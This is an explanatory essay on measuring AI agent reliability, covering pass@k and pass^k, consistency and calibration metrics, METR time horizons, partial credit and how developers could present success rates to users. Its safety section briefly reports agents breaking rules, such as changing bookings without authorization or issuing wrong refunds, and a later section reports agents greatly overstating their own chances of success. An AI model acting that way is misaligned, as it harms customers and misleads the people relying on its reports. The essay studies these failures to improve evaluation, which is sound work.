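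The experiment should also include a real choice, such as whether to pay a small fee to have the report checked before sending it, because people don't always predict their own use of AI well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33% of simple tasks, but people who had the option used it on 47%. An owner might likewise predict that the agent will get an 80-invoice job wrong half the time, yet still send the report to the bookkeeper unchecked.

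## Measures of agent success and what each leaves out

An experiment of that kind must compare people's answers with a measured success rate, and evaluators can choose from several such rates. Two agents with the same average success rate can serve the same user very differently.

### One average, two agents

Suppose an evaluator tests two agents on one invoice job from each of five firms. Four firms have only domestic invoices, and the fifth also has one in euros. The first agent is erratic and has an 80% chance of getting each job right on any attempt. The second is consistent, always getting the four domestic jobs right and the euro job wrong.

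The usual measure is the average success rate on a single attempt, written pass@1. It is 80% for both agents. Two other measures need repeated attempts at the same task. If p is the chance of success on one attempt at a task, and attempts are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The evaluator works out the figure for each task and then averages over the tasks.

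| Measure | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

These two agents are the extremes, so any other agent with an 80% average has a pass^5 between 33% and 80%. An evaluator who simply raised the average to the fifth power would get 33% for both agents.

The small firm's owner has an invoice in euros, so the consistent agent would get the report wrong every month, while the erratic agent would get it right four months in five. For a firm with only domestic invoices, the consistent agent would get every report right, and the erratic agent would have a 7% chance of getting all twelve of a year's monthly reports right. Running the job twice and comparing the reports would expose many of the erratic agent's mistakes, but the consistent agent might well make the same mistake converting the euros both times.

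pass@k is the right measure for users who can tell which attempt succeeded, such as programmers with good tests. An owner with five different reports and no way to tell which is correct gains little from knowing that one of them probably is.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for agents in τ-bench (2024), which simulates customer service. The agent talks to a customer and issues refunds or changes bookings in a database. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% and a pass^8 of 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1*. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. The notation is easy to confuse, and *Beyond pass@1* prints the 25% as "pass@8", although an agent's pass@8 can't be lower than its pass@1.

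The two measures can also differ widely for stronger agents on long tasks. METR estimated that 19 of its software engineering tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time but only four (21%) reliably.

A pass^k figure also means little without k. The erratic agent scores 51% over three attempts, 33% over five and 17% over eight.

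### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Repeated attempts under identical conditions can't show what happens when a user words the request differently or a website fails to respond. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides reliability into four dimensions, drawn from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

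Consistency is how similar an agent's runs are on the same task. For outcomes, the metric is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the observed success rate on a task. The erratic agent scores 0.36 and the consistent agent scores 1. An agent that failed every job every time would also score 1, because the researchers wanted a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy. With few runs, the metric makes agents look more consistent than they are. At five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average, because it would sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck. Other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.

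Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If an agent normally gets 80% of jobs right but only 60% when the owner rephrases the request, its robustness to wording is 0.75. The researchers also made tools fail at random and changed details such as date formats.

Predictability depends on how well an agent's confidence matches its results. After each task, the researchers asked the agent for a confidence c between 0 and 1, and compared it with the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The main score is

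1 − average of (c − y)²

If the consistent agent gave 80% confidence for all five jobs, its confidence would match its average success rate. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the owner couldn't tell which report to distrust. It would score 0.84, compared with 1 if it gave 100% for the domestic jobs and 0% for the euro job. Rabanser and colleagues call this ability to separate successes from failures "discrimination".

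Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as changing a booking without authorization, and how serious the violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out another 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answer keys. Including those tasks made the agents look worse calibrated, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

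Over those two years, accuracy improved substantially, but overall reliability (an average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration got noticeably better. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Most agents performed well when tools failed, but rewording an instruction lowered some models' success rates.

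Despite these results, agents may fail less often than they did in 2024. If an old model never completes a task and a new one completes it half the time, outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although the user is better off. Robustness to failing tools was already near its maximum for most models, so it had little room to improve. Still, because consistency scores are low, a user who sees an agent succeed once at a job can't count on the same result next month. The study doesn't cover the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models, which may be more consistent.

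Unpredictable failures matter more when nobody checks an agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A programmer reviews an assistant's code before using it, but nobody reviews an unattended agent's payment to a supplier before it is sent.

### Success rates at different task lengths

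None of these metrics measures how reliability changes with task length. *Beyond pass@1* proposes a "reliability decay curve", which plots pass^k against task duration. Its benchmark has 396 tasks in four groups by estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each group has 33 tasks each in software engineering, web research and document processing. The researchers ran each of ten open-source models three times on every task with each of two kinds of supporting software, for 23,392 runs in all.

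The effect of task length depended heavily on the kind of work. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One possible reason is that human time is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Merging several large files may take a person hours of careful reading but an agent only a few commands. The paper records the expected number of agent steps separately because the two could differ a lot in its pilot tests.

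Those scores are partial credit rather than pass^3, so 0.44 doesn't mean that agents completed 44% of the longest software tasks. The paper also uses partial credit to summarize how steeply reliability falls, because partial credit still separates good models from bad ones when almost no run succeeds completely.

In *Beyond pass@1*, some models moved several places in the ranking between tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and tasks of over two hours. In DELEGATE-52, by contrast, the ranking after two interactions was almost the same as after twenty. This may be because DELEGATE-52 adds more of the same work, while the longer tasks in *Beyond pass@1* are different jobs from the shorter ones. If so, a ranking on short tasks is a weaker guide to which models do best on long tasks when the long tasks involve different work.

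The paper also measures how much success rates vary from task to task, and divides the variance on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours by the variance on the shortest tasks. The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middling ones. The paper treats a high ratio as a sign of ability rather than a defect, because a model that fails every long task has no variance, whereas one that always completes half of them and never completes the rest has the maximum.

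The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. The paper's software flags a meltdown when an agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes disorganized. The paper attributes the high rate to these models trying more ambitious plans. For all ten models, supporting software that gave agents a memory of earlier work either lowered scores on long tasks or left them unchanged.

### Choosing a time-horizon threshold

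Time horizons combine success and duration in a single number, which makes them easy to quote. But the number depends heavily on the success threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at one threshold and 15 minutes at another.

A 50% success rate can be good enough if the user notices failures and can do the job instead. Suppose a job takes a person two hours by hand, and instructing the agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. With a 50% success rate, the job takes the person an average of 75 minutes (15 minutes plus half of 120), a saving of 45 minutes. With an 80% success rate, the average is 39 minutes. Delegating saves time on average whenever the success rate is above 12.5%, if the check catches every failure.

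At 80%, one job in five fails, so the user still has to check the work. The published 80% horizon is also less reliable than it looks. METR fits one curve with two parameters to all its results, so the 80% horizon depends partly on how the agent does on much harder tasks. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that a model that gets better at tasks it solves only 20% of the time can get a shorter 80% horizon, even if its success on easier tasks hasn't changed. The improvement on hard tasks flattens the curve, which lowers the predicted success rate on easy ones.

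A user who wants to send a report without checking it needs something like a 99% horizon, which METR doesn't publish. According to the note, measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and almost all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% were impossible, a perfect agent would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR says on its results page that the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time.

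Extending a curve from the other thresholds doesn't give a reliable 99% horizon. Hamilton compared two curves that both fit METR's data well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty.

People misread the 50% horizon as the time an agent can work on its own. METR's January note, by one of the original study's main authors, lists this misreading first among its limitations, and it is also the first question METR answers on its results page. Other complaints are more general. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review's November 2026 article on METR's update said people had often misinterpreted the original plot because its measures are complex. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who told the same magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". None of these sources is a survey, so they show that the misreading occurs but not how common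 it is.

An agent's time horizon is measured in the time a person would need for the task, but the name and the unit make it easy to mistake for the agent's running time. Suppose an agent has a five-hour 50% horizon and works five times as fast as a person. If it spends five hours alone on one job, it is attempting about 25 hours of human work. Under the Weibull curve for a typical agent, it has a 16% chance of success. Even a user who understood the unit and gave the agent a job that takes a person five hours would see it fail half the time.

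METR also warns that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are harmful and hard to spot. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require an agent to look at a screen and operate a computer than on software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that agents were no less likely to complete expensive jobs than cheap ones, although a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. According to METR's note, the reason is unclear.

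Time horizons also leave out jobs that are long only because they are repetitive. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. This definition is sensible for measuring how complex a problem an agent can handle. But if the owner asks an agent to record a hundred invoices, each of which takes a person five minutes, METR's definition treats them as five-minute tasks. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each one right looks excellent on that definition, but if the errors are independent, it will get all hundred right only 37% of the time.

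The figures can change after publication. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical method that had shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This change is small compared with the wide confidence intervals of recent estimates.

### Partial credit

Developers usually want to know where a run went wrong, and none of the measures of whole-task success can tell them. A per-step success rate can, if someone has labelled every step. A cheaper method is to score a few checkpoints, or subtasks, along the way. *Beyond pass@1* divides each task into three to six subtasks, gives each a weight w so that the weights add up to 1, and adds up the weights of the subtasks the agent completed correctly:

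score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

Here m is the number of subtasks, and each c is 1 if the agent completed the subtask correctly and 0 if it didn't.

In one of the tasks, an agent has to fix a program that sends far too many requests to its database. The agent gets 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the requests, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the supplied tests. It can therefore score 0.80 with a repair that fails the tests and that a programmer would reject. Epoch saw the same problem when agents met 65% of the grading criteria but produced no work that met the standard for employees.

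The score also depends on how the evaluator treats the consequences of an early mistake. Suppose the invoice job has five checkpoints: opening the files (0.1), reading the invoices (0.3), matching the payments (0.3), calculating the total (0.2) and sending the report (0.1). The agent reads 1,450 as 1,540 but does everything else correctly with the figures it has. If the evaluator checks only whether the agent handled the inputs to each checkpoint properly, the reading alone fails and the score is 0.7. If the evaluator compares every result with the correct one, the matching and the total fail too, and the score is 0.2. The first method is more useful to a developer because it shows that the problem began with the reading. The second is closer to the owner's view, but it still gives credit for sending the bookkeeper a wrong report.

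Partial credit overstates an agent's success most when the early parts are easy and the last part decides whether the work is usable. An agent that completes eight of the ten steps in a bank transfer, for example, may have achieved nothing. *Beyond pass@1* orders its subtasks from simplest to hardest, so an agent that always gives up before the hardest part can still score fairly well. Partial credit is sometimes deserved, as when an agent translates eight of ten letters correctly and someone can identify the two bad ones, leaving the user with eight good letters.

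### What a failure costs

Every success rate described so far treats all failures alike, whether the agent stops and asks for help or pays the wrong supplier. Suppose one agent gets 95% of invoice jobs right, and each failure causes a double payment of $2,000 that the firm never recovers. Another gets 85% right, and when it can't finish, it stops and leaves the owner with $20 worth of extra work. The expected loss per job is the chance of failure multiplied by its cost:

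First agent: 0.05 × $2,000 = $100

Second agent: 0.15 × $20 = $3

pass@1 ranks the first agent higher, and so does pass^k if each agent is equally reliable on every job. The owner would lose over thirty times as much by following either ranking.

The safety score in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is a partial exception. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a rule violation and the average severity of the violations. An AI judge rates each violation as low, medium or high severity, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On τ-bench, recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

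However, a serious violation counts only four times as much as a minor one under these weights. An agent that exposes customers' private data in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor breach in 4%. The actual harm can differ by a factor of thousands. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

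METR expects that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If the number of interventions halves but each takes twice as long, the supervisor saves no time on repairs even though the success rate has gone up.

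## How to present success rates to users

A developer that reports "99% of actions correct" leaves the owner of the small firm to work out the chance that a whole report is right. The experiments with marbles and contraceptives suggest that most people would do this badly. The developer can make the calculation easier, or do it for the owner and publish the answer.

### Making the calculation easier

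McCloy and colleagues tested whether better questions help people work out cumulative risk. In their first experiment, 37 people in Dublin, most of them undergraduates, solved three problems. One described a village where an eye infection strikes 30% of people each year. Participants estimated, year by year, how many of 1,000 villagers would escape it for three years. For about half the participants, the questions about the second and third years referred to the whole village. For the others, the second question covered only the 700 villagers who had escaped infection in the first year, and the third covered only the 490 who had escaped in both years.

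People who answered the narrower questions got 22.0 of 24 answers right on average, compared with 15.4 for the others. The correct number of villagers after three years is 343. The most common mistakes were to subtract 300 every year, which leaves 100, or to keep answering 700.

A second experiment asked 58 students how many people would fall ill from eating a toxic fruit. The narrower questions helped again, but when the students then had to say how many of the 1,000 would stay well after three portions, only about half of those given the narrower questions were right, compared with about a fifth of the others.

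A developer could describe an agent in the same way. If the agent gets 99% of steps right and errors are independent, 82 of 100 jobs have no error after 20 steps. Of those 82, 67 still have none after 40 steps, then 55 after 60, 45 after 80 and 37 after 100. The reader can see the number shrink without multiplying. But McCloy and colleagues' participants worked through only three stages, and they had to write down each answer. A customer glancing at a product page may give the numbers much less attention.

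### Counts or percentages

Psychologists often recommend giving counts, such as "80 out of 100", instead of percentages. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, apply this advice to machine learning, citing research in which counts reduced errors of judgment. They did not themselves test it on users of machine learning.

McCloy and colleagues tested whether people judge cumulative risk better when they read counts instead of percentages, and found no benefit. Participants who read "30 out of every 100 people" got 18.3 answers right on average, and those who read "30%" got 19.3, a difference well within chance. But the groups had only 18 and 19 people, and everyone had to answer in counts, including those who had read percentages. The experiment therefore can't rule out that counts help people who would otherwise think only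 in percentages.

Counts can also show how much evidence there is. Kliegr and colleagues warn that people pay too much attention to a success rate and too little to the sample size behind it. For someone who needs a success rate of at least 70%, an agent that succeeded in 80 of 100 tests is a safer choice than one that succeeded in 9 of 10, despite its lower observed rate. The 95% lower confidence bound is about 72% for the first agent and 61% for the second.

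### Turning multiplication into addition

Since people find adding easier than multiplying, a developer might also look for a scale on which the chances add up. Logarithms provide one, because

log(A × B) = log A + log B

*Reducing cognitive biases in probabilistic reasoning by the use of logarithm formats* (Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues, 2011) asked 30 students to judge the chance that a patient had two unrelated viruses, showing half of them percentages and the other half logarithms. When the students had learned only what the numbers meant, logarithms did not significantly improve their judgments. After instructions with worked examples, students using percentages still rated having both viruses as more likely than having one of them in 6.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for students using logarithms.

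Even with percentages, though, the typical error after instruction was only 1.4 percentage points, so people can manage the multiplication once someone has explained it. Logarithms helped more in a harder task, where students combined evidence about a disease. After 180 practice problems with feedback, students who had to add two logarithms gave exactly the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had to multiply the two original numbers.

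The researchers used logarithms to test a theory of judgment and did not recommend them as a practical format. On their logarithmic scale, an agent with a 99% per-step success rate scores −0.0044 per step and −0.44 over 100 steps. The owner would have to convert −0.44 back into a 37% chance of success.

The average number of errors also adds up across steps, and is easier to understand. But a reader who sees "one error per job" could easily conclude that every job fails, even though 37% have no errors.

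In the whiskey study by Juslin and colleagues, many students learned to add the error rates and report somewhat less than the total. Reporting three quarters of the total works well for the study's four steps, but for 100 steps with a 1% error rate each, it gives a 75% chance of failure instead of 63%, and for 200 steps it gives 150%. These formats all need either instruction or a final conversion, and none accounts for recovery from errors, so a developer that has measured whole-task success would do better to publish that rate.

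### Published figures and personal experience

Users also have to believe a published figure and act on it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied this with a model that predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people each made 40 such predictions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the model's and could then change theirs.

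Some participants read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The researchers had built models that really had these accuracies but made identical predictions for the 40 dates, so any difference in how people used the predictions came from the stated figure.

People who were shown a figure of 90% or 95% for the model followed it more often than people who were shown 60%, 70% or no figure. Within each group, the exact figure made little difference. If users of agents also sort figures into "high" and "low", they may treat per-step success rates of 99% and 99.9% as the same. On a 100-step task with independent errors, those rates lead to end-to-end success rates of 37% and 90%.

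Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 dates. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before this feedback, and about 1.4% afterwards. In a second experiment, the model was right on only 55% of the first 20 dates, and after the feedback, people who had read 60% and people who had read 90% no longer differed detectably in how often they switched. A third experiment with a wider gap, 50% versus 90%, found a lasting effect.

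Yin and colleagues also looked at what people seemed to compare the model with. Their data fit the idea that people trust a model more after learning that it outperformed them, unless its observed accuracy is far below its stated accuracy.

These were single predictions by a simple model, and the participants received an exact score, whereas agent users mostly have to keep track of results themselves. In the 2026 experiment with bids on a diagram tool, participants also saw the tool's record, but they changed their bids far less than it justified. Still, both experiments suggest that a user who has watched ten small jobs succeed may give little weight to a warning about long ones. A published success rate for long jobs doesn't contradict that experience, but users may not realize this unless the rate for short jobs appears next to it.

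### Forecasts for individual tasks

A product could show a forecast for each task before the agent starts, instead of a general success rate. The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the agent. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tests this on 100 difficult software repairs, which needed changes to about four files on average. For each repair, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, when it could read the code but not run it, and again after seeing the finished repair. In another version of the second estimate, the agent had to look for bugs first.

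| Model | Actual success | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate in the table is far too high. Looking for bugs brought the estimates closest to the actual success rates, but it cost about twice as much as an ordinary review ($0.52 per task instead of $0.23), and Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was still almost three times its actual success rate.

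A user choosing which jobs to delegate also needs forecasts that are higher for the jobs that will succeed. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than guessing. Estimates made before the work scored 62% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 53% for Gemini 3 Pro and 64% for Claude Opus 4.5. The ordinary review scored lower for all three (58%, 51% and 55%), even though the reviewing agent had seen the finished repair. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

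Asking for an estimate of success during the work was no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, and it fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. A user who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped some tasks that would have succeeded. Asking several models doesn't help either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

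Developers can correct the agent's general overconfidence without asking it anything new, by comparing its past estimates with the results and rescaling future estimates to match. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling the estimates from the ordinary review reduced the average gap between estimates and results from 42 percentage points to 1, while having the agent look for bugs reduced it only to 30. But rescaling doesn't make the agent better at predicting which tasks will fail. If its original estimates are barely higher for successes than for failures, nearly all the rescaled estimates will be close to its overall success rate of 35%, so the user learns little beyond that rate.

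All three models are about a year old. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models are better calibrated, but a newer model's confidence doesn't always separate its successes from its failures any better.

Past results on similar work may predict success better than the agent's own opinion. Suppose half of a team's tasks were monitoring and half were writing serving code, and the agent succeeded at the rates OpenAI reported, 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. A forecast based only on the kind of task would score 77% on the measure above, higher than any of the three models' scores. This comparison favors the method, because the two kinds of work had very different success rates, whereas the 100 software repairs were all of one kind. But the method needs only a record of how earlier tasks turned out.

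### What developers publish

Some developers already publish success rates by task length. OpenAI's November figures are close to what users need, but they describe its own researchers' tasks, so an accountant can't use them to tell how often an invoice report will be right. Readers of Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon have to work out a time horizon from internal results, which customers are unlikely to do. METR's time horizons cover many models but are based mostly on software tasks.

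Most test results give only an average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks don't report whether an agent recognizes when it is likely to fail, and don't distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file. They contrast these benchmarks with aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Unlike "99% of actions correct", that target specifies both the kind of failure and the amount of use.

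### A worked statement

Suppose a developer wants to replace "99% of actions correct" with something the owner can use. Reconciling 12 invoices took 20 steps, one per invoice plus eight others. Jobs with 5, 20 and 80 invoices would therefore take 13, 28 and 88 steps. The product rule predicts that 88%, 75% and 41% of the reports will be right.

The developer should run the jobs and publish the measured success rates instead of those predictions, which assume that the agent never recovers and that every error matters. Suppose it runs 200 jobs of each size, and 190, 170 and 120 of the reports are completely correct. The success rates are then 95%, 85% and 60%. These are higher than the predictions, roughly as if the agent corrected half its errors.

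The developer also checks how often the agent warned that something might be wrong. Of the 120 wrong reports, 90 came without a warning. These are not all silent errors, because a careful owner would notice some of them, but the developer can count missing warnings without knowing how careful each owner is. The statement could then read:

> **Matching supplier invoices to bank payments** was tested in November 2026 on 200 jobs of each size. Reports were completely correct 95 times out of 100 with 5 invoices, 85 out of 100 with 20, and 60 out of 100 with 80. Three out of four wrong reports came with no warning, so it's worth checking the report before you pay anyone.

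The owner, who has 12 invoices a month, can see that the success rate should be between 85% and 95%, and so can expect about one wrong report a year. The owner also learns not to assume that a report without a warning is correct. Suppose the agent never gives a false alarm, and the share of wrong reports that come without a warning is the same for every size of job. Then out of 100 reports on 80 invoices, 60 are correct, 30 are wrong without a warning and 10 are wrong with one. A third of the reports without a warning (30 out of 90) are therefore wrong.

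With 200 test jobs of each size, the success rates have margins of error of about 3 percentage points for the shortest jobs, 5 for the middle ones and 7 for the longest. Giving the number of test jobs lets an expert calculate these margins, and rounding the rates to the nearest five percentage points would stop other readers from taking them too literally.

### Where the statement could mislead

The owner can count invoices before starting, but many users don't know how long a job will be. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a fault may not know whether it will take 20 minutes or two days. Giving success rates for three job sizes helps a little, because it shows how much a wrong guess would matter. If the owner expects 20 invoices and finds 80 in the folder, the chance of a correct report drops from 85% to 60%. An agent could also look through the material and report the size of the job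 before the user commits. For open-ended work such as research, where even the agent can't estimate the length, success rates by kind of request may be more useful than rates by length.

The figures will also go out of date quickly. If agents improve as fast at invoice work as they have on METR's tasks, the 60% for the largest jobs would rise to about 88% within a year under the Weibull curve for a typical agent. A new version could also be worse at this job, so the developer should withdraw the statement whenever it changes the model, repeat the tests, and publish new figures. The 600 test runs are a modest expense for invoices because a program can check the answers, but a developer may not be able to retest every new version if people have to grade the work.

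An accurate average can still mislead users about their own jobs. Suppose that one in five of the 20-invoice jobs included an invoice in a foreign currency, and the agent got 37% of those jobs right and 97% of the others. The overall rate is the stated 85%, but an owner with an invoice in euros should expect 37%. The developer could add a line about foreign currencies, but only 40 of the 200 test jobs included them, so that line would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Each further breakdown of the results needs more tests. A sensible compromise is to name the one or two common features that lower the success rate most.

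Showing a low success rate could also discourage people from using an agent that would have saved them time. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people who read that a model had low accuracy followed it less often, even though its predictions were the same. The effect shrank once they had seen the model's results, but someone who never tries an agent won't see its results. Withholding failure rates may not prevent this, because many people already worry about agents failing. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

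A 60% success rate can still save time if the owner checks every report and catches every mistake, as in the earlier example of a two-hour job. An owner who intends to pay suppliers without checking is right to be put off by that rate.

The developer could therefore show the expected time saved next to the success rate, and test whether adding it changes what people do. In the experiment with 5, 20 and 80 invoices, one group could read "99% of actions correct", a second could read the statement above, and a third could read that statement plus the time saved. The best version would bring people's estimates closest to the measured rates and lead them to delegate the 80-invoice job but pay to have it checked.
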